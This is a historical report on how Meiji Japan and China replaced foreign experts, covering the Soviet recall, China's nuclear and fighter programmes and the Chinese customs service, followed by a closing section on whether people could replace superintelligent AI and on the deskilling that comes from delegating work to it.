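The nuclear programme had about fourteen months to prepare before the last Soviet specialists went home. During that time, the specialists who remained could tell their Chinese colleagues less and less. The experts at the Institute of Atomic Energy left in June 1960, and five who were installing equipment at a plant in Lanzhou left on 8 July, before Moscow had announced the general recall. By 23 August, all the Soviet specialists in the programme had gone. They took important blueprints, though some left documents behind for the Chinese.

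### What the nuclear programme had left

The Soviet Union had agreed to help with 30 nuclear industrial projects, but only nine were complete by September 1960. Design work was finished or nearly finished for 16, and equipment for 13. Nine projects had to shut down because Soviet equipment and materials never arrived. Shen and Xia add that Chinese engineers often had to start projects over because they had not mastered the key technology before the experts left.

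The programme was better supplied with scientists. Qian Sanqiang, who directed the main physics institute, had earned his doctorate in Paris, and Wang Ganchang had earned his in Berlin. Wang later spent more than three years at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, and became its deputy director before coming home in February 1960. The Soviet Union and its allies had set up the Dubna institute in 1956. China paid a fifth of its costs, and many of China's leading nuclear physicists worked there. One of them, the theorist Zhou Guangzhao, valued the open arguments at Dubna as much as the help from Soviet colleagues.

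American intelligence agencies estimated in April 1962 that China had only about 2,000 well-trained and experienced researchers in all fields (State Department, *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities*, 1962). About 600 of these had trained to doctoral level in the West. Another 1,000 had recently returned from the Soviet Union with similar degrees but little experience. A former head of the physics institute recalled that it grew from about 60 nuclear physicists to 6,000 between 1957 and 1959. If the American estimate is even roughly right, most of the 6,000 must have been technicians and other staff.

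The Chinese government moved these few people, and many less qualified ones, into the nuclear programme. In January 1955 Zhou Enlai complained that good physicists were spending their time as university administrators and said they had to return to research. If a university could find nobody else to be dean, it could have an honorary one. In April 1956 the party ordered other departments to give up people for nuclear work within about three months:

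| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| University graduates | 2,462 |
| Graduates of technical schools | 760 |
| Officials and technical staff | 1,895 |
| Workers | 5,055 |
| Total | 10,172 |

The order acknowledged that this would cause hardship, because other departments were also short of staff. After the Soviet refusal, Zhou told the nuclear ministry to scale back its less urgent projects and asked every other part of the economy to support the ministry.

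The programme seems to have kept its funding during the economic collapse. The Americans learned from army documents captured in Tibet that China had cut its defence budget in 1961 and sharply reduced supplies to the armed forces, but the agencies doubted that the cuts had much effect on work on a bomb. The State Department's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) described advanced weapons as a heavy drain on China's few scientists and engineers, and said that other important industries had probably suffered as a result.

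### The test and the American forecasts

The table compares the American forecasts with the date of the test.

| Forecast | When analysts expected a first test |
|---|---|
| CIA, January 1961 | Most likely 1963 if Soviet aid continued, and later by an unknown amount if it did not |
| Intelligence agencies, April 1962 | Early 1963 at the soonest, but probably after 1963, perhaps by several years |
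| Intelligence agencies, July 1963 | Early 1964 at the soonest from the one suitable plant they had found, but more likely late 1964 or 1965 |
| Intelligence agencies, August 1964 | Probably after the end of 1964 |
| Actual date | 16 October 1964 |

China tested a nuclear bomb seven weeks after the CIA's last forecast, *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), which did not expect a test so soon. Photographs showed that a test site in the western desert could be ready in about two months. This puzzled the analysts, because the only plant they knew of that might be making the bomb's material could not have made enough before the middle of 1965. They believed that the plant at Lanzhou was still unfinished, but it supplied the material for the bomb.

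Shen and Xia say the Soviet withdrawal may have postponed China's first nuclear test. The test took place in 1964, a year later than the CIA had forecast, but that gap is not a reliable measure of the delay. The CIA called its evidence fragmentary, and later forecasts show how little the Americans knew about the programme. China still built the bomb in less than the eight years it had allowed itself in 1959.

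In January 1961 the CIA wrongly expected that China, without Soviet help, would have to cut back or cancel its plans for atomic bombs. By April 1962 US intelligence agencies had come to believe that the work was too far advanced for China to abandon it.

Historians disagree about how much China had depended on the Soviets. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues that it had not depended on them, because the programme was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviet experts left. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six nuclear agreements it had signed with the Soviet Union. The first argument is about whether China could finish the bomb alone, and the second is about whether it could have started alone and been as quick. Both can be right if China depended on Soviet help in 1955 but needed little of it by 1960.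 The evidence fits this reading fairly well, although the nine abandoned projects suggest that China still needed some help.

### Why fighter production stopped

Soviet engineers had built up the Chinese aircraft industry in stages. Heymann (1975), in *China's Approach to Technology Acquisition*, describes how they re-equipped the old Japanese aircraft factories in Manchuria. From 1954 the main factory, at Shenyang, assembled training aircraft from supplied parts, then made some of the parts itself, and finally built whole aircraft. It did the same with the MiG-15 fighter. By mid-1959 Shenyang was making 25 MiG-17s a month with Chinese-built engines and preparing to make the supersonic MiG-19.

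The Soviets taught the Chinese how to manufacture aircraft but little about designing them. During the Great Leap Forward, students and workers at several colleges tried to make up for this by building nearly a dozen aircraft "of original Chinese design", one in 48 days. Heymann found that they were modest adaptations of existing, mostly Soviet models and used standard Soviet engines.

In January 1961 the CIA forecast that without Soviet help, China would probably have to stop making jet fighters and use its factories to repair the ones it had, perhaps taking some apart for spares. It would have to give up its plan to build a large jet at Xi'an, but could probably go on making helicopters and small biplanes. The CIA thought engines would be a particular problem because China could not yet make the alloys that withstand the heat inside a jet engine, and mined very little of the nickel and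 chrome needed for those alloys. It also relied on the Soviet Union for designs, weapons, instruments, some electronics and spare parts.

Heymann's account largely confirms this. Work on the MiG-17, the MiG-19 and the helicopter stopped after the Soviet withdrawal, so the CIA was too optimistic about the helicopter. The industry was nearly paralyzed for more than three years, and MiG-19 production resumed only in 1964. The factory at Xi'an did make a large jet, a copy of the Tu-16 bomber, but not until 1967.

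It is less certain that fighter production stopped completely. In April 1962 American intelligence agencies believed that it was continuing at a low rate, though they admitted having no information from after mid-1960. Heymann had hindsight but also worked from a distance, relying mainly on published sources and interviews with foreign traders. Heymann knew of only one group of foreign experts who had seen inside a Chinese aircraft factory in the previous twelve years, a small group from Rolls-Royce in 1972. Both accounts agree that the withdrawal did serious damage.

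But the withdrawal cannot have caused all the quality problems. According to the trade website Airforce Technology, China's first copy of the MiG-19 flew in September 1959, while Soviet experts were still there. China cancelled it because of poor quality and performance. Shenyang started again in 1961 with a new version, the J-6, which entered service in September 1964. The first copy's cancellation suggests that the aircraft industry was far from fully protected from the Great Leap, although Heymann believed that the industry's importance had spared it the worst.

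### Foreign designs and engines after 1964

China made the J-6 for many years but was slow to replace it. In 1969 it began making a copy of the MiG-21, the next Soviet fighter, but it made only modest numbers and cut back or suspended production in about 1972. The first fighter it designed itself, which Heymann calls the F-9, also entered service in 1969, but most of its airframe and perhaps all of its engine derived from the MiG-19.

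Heymann judged that China was about twenty years behind the West in 1975. Chinese engines were comparable to those American aircraft first used between 1952 and 1956. In 1973 China had opened talks with Rolls-Royce about making the British Spey engine under licence. Heymann thought the Spey could move Chinese industry forward by about ten years, which would still leave it ten years behind.

*China's Air Force Enters the 21st Century* (Allen, Krumel and Pollack, 1995) found that China still could not develop and manufacture advanced weapons for air warfare. A RAND study quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Revolution for China's Air Force* found that nearly all the air force's weapons around 2000 derived from 1950s Soviet designs.

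The first big improvement in China's air force came from going back to Russia for aircraft, some thirty years after the Soviet experts were recalled. According to the Mitchell Institute (2022), an American research group that studies air power, China acquired Russian Su-27 fighters in the 1990s and then built large numbers of its own versions. China was in a much stronger bargaining position this time, because the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russian factories badly needed customers.

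In about 2011, *China's Quest for Advanced Military Aviation Technologies* put China roughly two decades behind the most advanced air forces, but found that it no longer depended entirely on other countries. By 2025 it had more than 1,900 fighters, according to *China's Fighter Aircraft Development*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA. China still flies Su-30s and Su-35s bought from Russia, and many of its home-built fighters descend from the Su-27, so the institute goes too far in describing the whole fleet as "fully localised". China also used Russian engines in many of its own aircraft, including early J-20 stealth fighters, and switched the J-20 to Chinese engines only around 2020. It can now build modern fighters in large numbers without foreign experts, but reaching that point took about sixty years.

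### Explaining the difference

China's fighter and nuclear programmes recovered at almost the same time. The J-6 fighter entered service in September 1964, and China tested its first atomic bomb a month later. But the J-6 was a copy of an aircraft that Soviet factories had been making since the mid-1950s, whereas the bomb made China the world's fifth nuclear power. The nuclear programme's lead then grew. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, although American intelligence agencies had doubted in 1962 that it could have one before 1970.

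Greater Soviet help does not explain why the nuclear programme did better than the aircraft programme. Heymann writes that no field received more thorough Soviet assistance than aircraft, while the nuclear ministry had finished fewer than a third of its Soviet-backed projects.

The sources best support China's priorities as the reason for the gap in the early 1960s. Heymann argues that neither the economic collapse nor dependence on the Soviet Union fully explains more than three years of near-paralysis, and that a major reason was a decision in late 1959 to put bombs and rockets ahead of aircraft. Heymann inferred the decision from the outside and says only that it "apparently" happened. But the date fits the months after the Soviet refusal, and the American agencies reached a similar view in 1963 about where China's scientists had gone.

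The government also assigned experts according to its priorities. China's best-known expert on flight was Qian Xuesen, who had helped lead American missile research before returning home in 1955. The government put him in charge of missiles, not aircraft. The State Department's 1962 estimate said that China had an acute shortage of well-trained aeronautical scientists and almost no facilities for their research. The government could not have solved this just by moving people from one field to the other, since a nuclear physicist from Berlin or Dubna was not a jet engine designer. Still, it had started with few experts in either field and gave the nuclear field much more support.

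The nuclear programme also had more warning. The Soviet refusal in June 1959 pushed it to plan to work alone, while the aircraft industry kept receiving a lot of Soviet help until the experts left. Heymann does not discuss this difference, but it probably mattered, because factory managers who expect more shipments of engine parts have little reason to find another way of making them.

Fighters also needed more reliable suppliers than the bomb did. China needed only one working bomb to show that it could make one. The American agencies expected it to produce only one or two a year at first, so its scientists could give each a great deal of attention. An air force needs hundreds of aircraft that work every day and a steady supply of spare parts, and one missing alloy could hold up every engine. The agencies noticed in 1964 that some parts of the nuclear programme were well ahead of others,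 and that the government seemed willing to accept this. China could not accept such uneven progress in aircraft production, because a fighter cannot fly until its engine arrives. The bomb was still hard to make, since it required several large and difficult plants, but China needed those plants to produce only small quantities.

The speed of progress abroad better explains why Chinese fighters were still behind forty years later, when the government had had plenty of time to change its priorities. The MiG-19 was the most advanced fighter in mass production in the Soviet Union when China chose it in 1957 or 1958. By the time Chinese factories could make it properly, the Soviet Union had moved on to the MiG-21. China was about twenty years behind both in 1975 and around 2011, so its industry had improved roughly as fast as the leaders'. The sources do not test this explanation directly, and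 China's weakness in design and engines must also have contributed, since a country that can only copy existing aircraft will always be behind the countries that design them.

An outdated nuclear bomb loses much less of its value than an outdated fighter, which may be useless against a newer one. The 1951 Soviet design that Negin's delegation described in Beijing in 1958 was out of date by then, but any country that could build it had to be taken seriously. Japan's locomotive makers had a similar advantage, because their older engines could still pull trains during the forty years they took to catch up with foreign builders.

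## What made reversal possible in Japan and China

Japan and China both achieved reversal in most of the work that foreign experts had done for them, but in very different circumstances.

| | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the date | Japanese ministries, one contract at a time | The Soviet government, for nearly all the experts at once |
| Years of preparation | About 10 to 20 in most ministries | About ten at most, including three at each steel plant that received full training |
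| Trained people at hand | 86 engineers in 1880 and 482 in 1890 | About 15,000 people who had studied or trained in the Soviet Union, but only 958 fully trained researchers in the Academy of Sciences |
| Other suppliers | Several competing Western countries throughout | Hardly any in 1960, then Western Europe and Japan for civilian plants, but nobody for modern weapons |
| Main losses | Two ironworks that failed at first, one of which left its large furnaces idle for twelve years | Unfinished projects, more than three years with almost no new fighters, and slower growth at steel plants that never got their training |
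| Dependence that remained | Foreign locomotives until about 1912, much foreign steel, and foreign loans | Imported factories, and foreign fighter designs and engines for decades |

Both countries still needed foreign technology after the experts left. United Nations University's *Japan*, a study of how countries come to rely on their own technology, estimates that Japan took about 60 years to reach even the first stage of self-reliance, despite starting from a favourable position. In 1970 Japan was one of the world's largest economies, but it still paid about seven and a half times as much for foreign technology as it earned by selling its own.

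### Six conditions

The cases support six conditions of reversal, though not equally well:

1. Local people could learn the work within a few years.
2. The country had enough people ready to learn it.
3. The state could get equipment or knowledge from somewhere else.
4. The state could dismiss the experts, and nobody could force it to keep them.
5. The state could put up with worse results for a time.
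6. Its leaders had a strong reason to pay for independence.

The best-supported explanation is that local workers could learn the work in a few years, because the evidence comes from a comparison of 304 Chinese steel plants rather than a single case. Plants that had received about three years of Soviet training increased their lead over plants without it for decades after the trainers left. Fighter aircraft are the main counterexample. Chinese factories learned to build Soviet fighters within a few years, but China took about sixty years to build modern ones in large numbers with its own engines. People can apparently learn to run and copy a technology much faster than they can catch up with foreigners who are still improving it.

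Japan was also lucky in what it had to learn. Hayashi points out that the gap between Japan and the West in the mid-nineteenth century was much narrower than the later gap between rich and poor countries. Engineers could take a nineteenth-century machine apart and work out how to make it, as the Japanese did with imported locomotives. Hayashi calls late twentieth-century technology "black-box" technology because buyers can no longer learn it this way.

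It is harder to say how many trained people a country needs at the start. Japan had fewer than a hundred engineers when it began replacing its foreign experts, and China's nuclear programme began with a small group of physicists trained in Europe. Local people also needed some knowledge that the foreigners lacked. At Yawata, for example, the German engineers could not have taught them how to use Japanese coal. A state can train the people it needs if it has time, as Japan did with its engineering college.

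Trained people also need something to work with. The United Nations University study advises poorer countries to start by copying technology for which they already have the materials, machines, workers, managers and customers. The big furnaces at Kamaishi had neither good fuel nor enough customers.

Having other suppliers made reversal much easier. Japan imported steel while Yawata's furnace was shut down, and China bought Western and Japanese plants after the Soviet experts left. Other suppliers were not strictly necessary, since China built an atomic bomb even though nobody would sell it one. But China had already obtained much of the knowledge it needed, and it assigned scientists to the bomb before other projects. China's aircraft industry had neither foreign suppliers nor the same priority.

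The power to dismiss experts was clearest in Japan's Ministry of Finance, which overruled its banking adviser and let contracts lapse. Even at Yawata, where a German engineer commanded the Japanese staff, the government could end the experts' contracts when it wanted. China could also have dismissed its Soviet experts, although it could not make them stay. But none of these experts seriously tried to keep their posts against the government's will, so the cases do not show what would have happened if they had.

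Both states could tolerate bad results for years. Yawata lost money until 1910, and the Chinese air force went years with hardly any new fighters. But a state may survive harm that some of its people cannot. The Chinese government survived a famine that killed tens of millions. In Japan, Hayashi notes, the government violently suppressed people who lived near the Ashio copper mine and protested against its pollution. Neither disaster came from replacing foreign experts.

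The evidence is weakest for the claim that leaders need a strong reason to accept the burden of ending dependence, because it is easy to find a motive afterwards for anything a government did. Japan wanted to escape the unequal treaties, and China wanted a nuclear bomb that no ally could withhold. Yet Chinese leaders, who had always talked of self-reliance, turned down two Soviet offers to withdraw the experts. They seem to have preferred foreign help for as long as they could get it.

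Hayashi also lists stable political leadership as a basic condition of Japan's success. It surely helped, but China built its bomb during the Great Leap Forward, a famine and the break with its main ally. One party ruled China throughout, so some minimum of stability may still be necessary, but China's experience suggests that a country can manage with much less than Japan had.

Reversal does not seem to have depended on whether the foreign experts wanted local people to succeed them. Edmund Morel, the railway engineer, did want this, and he urged Japan to found an engineering school. But Japanese staff also took over at Yawata, where the German engineers, by one historian's account, looked down on their Japanese colleagues. In the Chinese customs service, the foreigner in charge expected Chinese staff to take over, but they waited decades.

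### The Chinese Maritime Customs Service

In 1853 rebels seized the walled Chinese city at Shanghai, and the government could no longer collect customs duties there properly. According to Brunero, in *Britain’s Imperial Cornerstone in China*, the city's chief official met the British, American and French consuls in June 1854 and agreed that each consul would choose a foreign inspector, whom the official would then appoint. By 1863 the arrangement had spread from one port to eleven. It became the Imperial Maritime Customs Service, later the Chinese Maritime Customs Service, and also ran lighthouses, harbours and, for a time, the post office.

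Horatio Nelson Lay, who later sold Japan's first foreign bonds, was the first Inspector General, or head of the whole service. In 1863 he bought a fleet in Britain for China's Qing government. The fleet's commander agreed to take orders only from Lay, so even the emperor would have had to go through him. The government dismissed Lay that November, and the foreign powers did not interfere.

His successor, Robert Hart, had been a British consular official and held the title for almost 48 years, until he died in 1911. Hart told the staff in 1864 that the Customs was "a Chinese and not a Foreign Service". The commissioners, who ran the individual ports, were to stay in the background and avoid offending Chinese officials. In 1906 Hart doubted that any foreigners would be left in the service by 1930 (Kwong, 1979). But it had a foreign Inspector General until 1950.

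Foreigners kept the senior posts throughout Hart's time. The service employed 735 foreigners and 3,471 Chinese in 1895, and 1,387 foreigners and 12,389 Chinese in 1907. The foreign share fell from about 17 to 10 per cent, but the number of foreigners nearly doubled, probably in part because the service had taken over the post office in 1896. Chinese employees on the office staff, which assessed duties and kept the accounts, rarely rose above clerk. Brunero finds that none held a responsible post there until after 1928.

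The service put much more effort into teaching foreigners Chinese than into teaching Chinese staff the foreigners' work. By the 1920s each new foreign assistant received $10 a month for six years to pay a language teacher, and had to pass examinations. Nobody could become a commissioner without the highest certificate. Chinese office staff moved between ports much less often than foreigners, so they saw less of the work. The Meiji government, by contrast, paid the American who ran the Yokohama post office extra to train his Japanese staff.

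China did not open a college to train customs officials until 1908, 54 years after the foreign inspectors started work in Shanghai. The 1908 date comes from *Chihyun Chang, Government, Imperialism and Nationalism in China* (唐, 2014), a review of Chang's book about the college's graduates.

### Why the foreigners stayed so long

The difficulty of the work does not explain why China's customs service depended on foreign commissioners. Customs officers had to value cargoes, apply a tariff and keep accounts, and Chinese clerks already did much of the routine work. Most commissioners had served for about twenty years before their appointment, but Frederick Maze, a nephew of the service's head, Robert Hart, was appointed after nine, so learning the job did not take twenty years.

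After 1929 Chinese staff began to reach senior posts, and some were soon doing delicate work. In 1932 Japan set up a separate state, Manchukuo, in Manchuria. *Cosmopolitan collaboration and wartime collaborationism* (Chang and Kao, 2024) describes how a Chinese official, Ding Guitang, and a Japanese commissioner then handled the negotiations over the customs houses there. This suggests that China had people who could have done senior work earlier, though one man's career is not much evidence.

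For the first thirty years or so, the main obstacle to replacing the foreigners was probably that the Qing government had too little reason to do it. The foreign-run customs service provided a steady income and sent the money to the central government, not the provinces. The old Chinese customs had been notoriously irregular, whereas the foreign-run service was so honest that even hostile Chinese historians praise it, according to Columbia University Press' *Hans van de Ven on the Chinese Maritime Customs Service*. Some Chinese were already demanding the removal of foreigners in the 1860s, but finance officials in Beijing had good reason to leave the service alone.

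After China lost its war with Japan in 1895, it borrowed heavily abroad to pay the indemnity, and so gave up much of its freedom to change its customs service. In October 1906 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, reminded the House of Commons that China had promised, when it took out loans in 1896 and 1898, that the customs administration would "remain as then constituted" until it had repaid them (Hansard, 1906). The 1898 loan was due to run until 1943.

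FCDO (1925), a British list of treaties, also includes notes of February 1898 in which China promised to appoint a Briton as Inspector General for as long as Britain traded more with China than any other country did. After the Boxer Rebellion of 1900, an uprising against foreigners, the foreign powers made China pay further indemnities out of customs revenue.

China could no longer treat its customs staff as a purely domestic matter. In April 1907 a member of the British Parliament asked whether Chinese staff had replaced four European members of the service, and whether Hart had agreed. The government replied that the member probably meant four Chinese clerks who had become assistants, three of whom worked at the Revenue Council in Beijing (Hansard, 1907).

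Foreign control then tightened. During the revolution of 1911, imperial officials fled their posts, and the foreign commissioners took charge of the revenue itself. They paid China's foreign creditors first, and foreign banks held what was left. In 1923 the revolutionary leader Sun Yat-sen threatened to take the customs revenue at Guangzhou, and foreign governments sent warships to stop him.

The Qing government therefore had less reason to replace the foreigners when it had more power to do so, and it had lost much of that power by the time Chinese nationalists made the service a major target. It also could not risk a few years of lower revenue, which might have forced it to default on its foreign debts. Japan had also pledged customs revenue for its first foreign loan, but it borrowed much less and kept foreigners from running its customs houses.

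This account may exaggerate how free China was before 1896. Foreign governments accepted Lay's dismissal, but his replacement was another Briton, and they might have objected to a Chinese one. According to 唐's summary of Chang's book, Chang takes nearly the opposite view, that the Chinese government controlled the service even though it looked foreign.

Events in the late 1920s partly support Chang's view, which fits them much better than it fits those of 1911 or 1923. The Beijing government dismissed Hart's successor, Francis Aglen, in 1927. Miles Lampson, the British minister in China, campaigned for Aglen's chosen replacement and wrote of the Customs Service that "under any but British leadership it would go to pieces". The new Nationalist government appointed Maze instead, over British objections. Maze was also British, but the government had recovered the power to choose who led the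 service, and it used that power to start promoting Chinese staff.

### Whether two successes prove anything

This report compares Japan and China because they succeeded in replacing their foreign experts, so the features they shared may not explain their success. Many countries that failed to replace theirs might have had the same features.

The customs service is a partial answer to this. It had a large Chinese staff, and the work was fairly easy to learn, but nobody replaced the senior foreigners for decades. That makes it more likely that the power to dismiss experts and a reason to use it mattered. The Hanyang ironworks supports the same conclusion, because it had to accept Japanese advisers after borrowing from Japan. In both cases, creditors could insist on foreign staff whom the Chinese might not have kept by choice.

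Some efforts in the two countries also failed, and comparing them with the successes is more informative than studying the successes alone. China's nuclear bomb and fighter aircraft programs had the same government, the same Soviet ally and almost the same cut-off of Soviet help, but very different results. The steel plants are even better evidence, because some received the training and others did not.

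Even so, six conditions are a lot to draw from about ten cases. With so few cases, a researcher can find a condition to fit almost any outcome. It is also hard to separate conditions that tended to occur together, such as having other suppliers and being able to bear a bad year. A proper test would cover every government that relied on foreign experts in this period, including those of Egypt, Siam and the Ottoman Empire, and compare those that replaced their experts with those that did not.

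Hayashi also warns against generalising from Japan. Japan was lucky to start when the technological gap was narrow, and lucky again after 1945, when countries traded technology more freely than ever before. The conditions reasonably explain what happened in Japan and China, but they might not be enough elsewhere.

### Planned replacement and sudden cut-off

Japan's planned replacement of its foreign experts went better than China's sudden loss of them, but these two cases cannot establish that planning was the reason. Japan had simpler machines to master and several countries willing to sell to it, whereas China lost its experts in the middle of a famine. Planning also did not prevent expensive mistakes, such as the oversized furnaces at Kamaishi and Yawata.

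The Chinese steel plants are better evidence of how much suddenness mattered. They all lost Soviet help in the recall, but it seems to have done lasting damage mainly at plants where training had not yet taken place.

Advance warning also seems to have helped. The nuclear programme had more than a year to plan for working alone, while the aircraft industry kept receiving help until the end.

A government that chooses when its foreign experts leave can make sure their replacements are trained first, but it has to set a date. Hart expected the foreigners to leave the customs service eventually, and China's leaders expected the Soviet experts to leave too, but neither set a date by which local staff had to be ready.

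## Whether the same conditions would hold with superintelligent AI

Present AI systems meet several of the conditions that let Japan and China replace their foreign experts. A customer can move to another AI company within months, and people can gain at least some of the systems' knowledge. Superintelligent AI would probably be much harder to replace, mainly because people would have little reason to maintain the skills needed to take over its work. This prediction is based on argument, since nobody has yet had to replace an AI that outperforms the best people in nearly every field.

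### Learning from an AI that knows more than any person

A British railway engineer could teach his Japanese staff because other people had taught him. A superintelligent AI might use methods that no person has learned and that people might be unable to follow. Researchers have tested something like this in chess, where computers have been stronger than the best humans for decades.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in the program that human players lacked, and tried to teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters. They worked in four steps:

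1. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a pattern in the program's internal numbers that was stronger in the chosen line, and treated each such pattern as a possible concept.
2. They kept only concepts that seemed to be present in AlphaZero's games and missing from human ones.
3. They showed examples of each concept to another AI, and kept the concepts that helped it improve.
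4. They tested the grandmasters on positions that called for a concept, showed them AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tested them again.

In the first step, a concept is a list of numbers *v* for which

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every move *t*

*z*⁺ₜ is the set of the program's internal numbers after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*⁻ₜ is the set after *t* moves of a rejected one. Many lists satisfy this condition, so the researchers took the one whose entries had the smallest total size. This makes most of the entries zero, which keeps the concept simple.

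After the lesson, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. In one position, AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, while most players would use a rook to press the attack on Black's king. AlphaZero's plan looks slow, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

So people can learn some things from a machine that no person knew before, but it is much less clear how much they can learn. Four players are too few to measure the effect well, and they were among the people best able to benefit. The researchers had also discarded every concept that another AI could not learn from examples, so the result does not show what share of AlphaZero's concepts can be taught. The study did not test whether the lessons brought anyone close to AlphaZero's overall strength.

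Some evidence also suggests that a chess program's best ideas are the least familiar ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. If stronger systems generally move further from human concepts, their methods will be harder to teach. But unfamiliar ideas can still be taught, since the grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study learned ideas that had been picked for being unfamiliar.

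Checking an AI's work can be easier than learning to do it. In mathematics, a computer can check each step of a proof. But people who can check one proof cannot necessarily produce the next, and most work is harder to check than mathematics. If an AI recommends a budget or a new design for a power station, no computer can verify that the recommendation is right, and people may not know for years whether it was. The Chinese steel plants with Soviet training did well because their workers could choose and adopt later methods on their own, an ability that the chess lessons did not test.

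### Catching up with a moving target

Even if people can learn from an AI, they may not learn fast enough to catch up with it. Let *G* be the gap between what the AI can do and what people can do. If people learn at speed *v* and the AI improves at speed *w*, the gap shrinks by *v* − *w* each year, so

years to catch up = *G* / (*v* − *w*)

If *w* is equal to *v* or greater, people never catch up.

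Suppose an AI runs a country's electricity grid. The country's engineers are 12 units of knowledge behind it and can learn 3 units a year.

| How fast the AI improves (units a year) | Years until the engineers catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 2.75 | 48 |
| 3 or more | never |

When the two speeds are close, a small change in either one makes an enormous difference to the result. The formula is only a rough guide, because knowledge has no natural unit and neither speed is likely to stay constant. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the same reservation about the similar gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it, and add that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate.

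AI has recently improved on standard tests much faster than people learn. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) divided leading models' scores on four tests, including medical and legal examinations, by human experts' scores. The average ratio rose from 0.57 for GPT-3.5 in March 2023 to 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Nothing suggests that the experts improved nearly as fast. The ratio cannot measure how far AI has since surpassed the experts, because Park and colleagues count any score above expert level as 1.

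People are therefore unlikely to catch up with the best AI while it keeps improving this quickly. But reversal requires only that people can carry on the activity at an acceptable level, and for many activities that level hardly changes. A city needs roughly as much clean water this year as it did last year. When the standard is fixed, *w* is zero, and the engineers in the example would need four years to reach it.

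China's first atomic bomb had to meet a fairly fixed standard, while the standard for its fighter jets kept rising. People who had come to depend on superintelligent AI could probably relearn how to supply water or teach children without it. But they might never be able to defend computer networks against attackers who still had the AI.

Even when the standard stays fixed, *G* could be very large. An AI that ran the water supply for twenty years might rebuild it in a way that only an AI could operate. People would then have to understand a system not designed for them, or build a simpler one.

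### Keeping enough people who could take over

Japan and China started with few trained people and gained more each year, whereas a society that relied on superintelligent AI could lose the many trained people it started with.

Park and colleagues collect evidence that this happens with existing technology. In one study, students who had unrestricted use of GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower than other students on a later examination without it. In another, 19 experienced doctors used AI for 12 weeks to look for growths in the bowel, and their detection rate without it was then 21 per cent lower than before. In a third, 38 per cent of airline pilots who had relied on autopilots for years failed basic tests of whether they knew what the aircraft was doing.

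These results are worrying but not directly comparable. The students had probably failed to learn a skill rather than lost one they once had. Lost skills may also be easy to relearn, and none of the three figures measures how long that takes.

Park and colleagues then built a mathematical model of how a whole society might become dependent on AI. In the model, *H* is human capability, *D* is the share of work that people delegate to AI, and *K* is the AI's capability. *H* and *D* range from 0 to 1.

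d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

The first equation is based on the assumptions that people need both existing skill and practice to learn more, and that they forget what they do not use. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets them relearn a little even after losing all their skill. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and when others are delegating too.

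In simulations, people stayed mostly capable as long as *K* was below 0.8. Their capability dropped sharply when *K* was around 0.85. It settled at about 0.16 when *K* was 0.9, and was below 0.05 when *K* was 0.95. Park and colleagues also tested a rule requiring people to do some of their work without AI. The table shows the results when *K* was 0.9.

| Share of work people must do without AI | Human capability in the long run |
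|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

The 20 per cent rule does preserve 92 per cent more capability, as the paper says, but it still leaves people with less than a third of their full capability. Occasional AI breakdowns also helped, because they forced people to practise. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, capability was 2.7 times as high as when it never failed.

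Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the sudden drop, which they call a hypothesis. Even the evidence for the rates is weak. They estimated each profession's rate from a single observation, so the model could hardly fail to fit it. They also fitted the model to mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet use as a stand-in for delegation, but many other things changed in those countries' schools between 2003 and 2022.

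For superintelligent AI, the model largely assumes its conclusion. An AI better than any person would have a *K* above 1, and *H* can never exceed 1, so *K* − *H* would always be positive. People would therefore keep delegating until they did everything through AI and forgot how to do it themselves. The second equation leaves out any reason to limit delegation, such as a law, a professional rule or a wish to stay independent.

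The model also overstates how long recovery would take. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their first equation implies that, with the AI gone, people would take about 4.6/α years to go from no capability to half of the maximum, where α is the learning rate. At the rate taken from the school data, 0.013, that is about 350 years. But Japan had almost no railway engineers in 1872, and within eight years its crews were digging a mountain tunnel. In the equation, people relearn only by practice, but Japan also had teachers, books and schools.

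A country that gave up AI would therefore need to have kept its human teachers and books. Park and colleagues similarly recommend preserving training programmes, documents and apprenticeships, because recovery in their model takes 78 units of time when people retain almost no capability and 28 when they retain a quarter of full capability.

Markets are unlikely to preserve these conditions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that once people believe AI will take over a job, they will stop training for it and firms will stop paying for the training, even before AI can do the work. The paper calls this anticipatory disinvestment. The resulting shortage of trained people then becomes another reason to use AI.

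A government could pay for the training. Meiji Japan trained engineers at a loss before there was any industry to employ them, but it expected to need them soon. A government that wanted to be able to do without AI would have to keep paying to train new generations of people while hoping never to need them.

### The Pentagon leaves Anthropic

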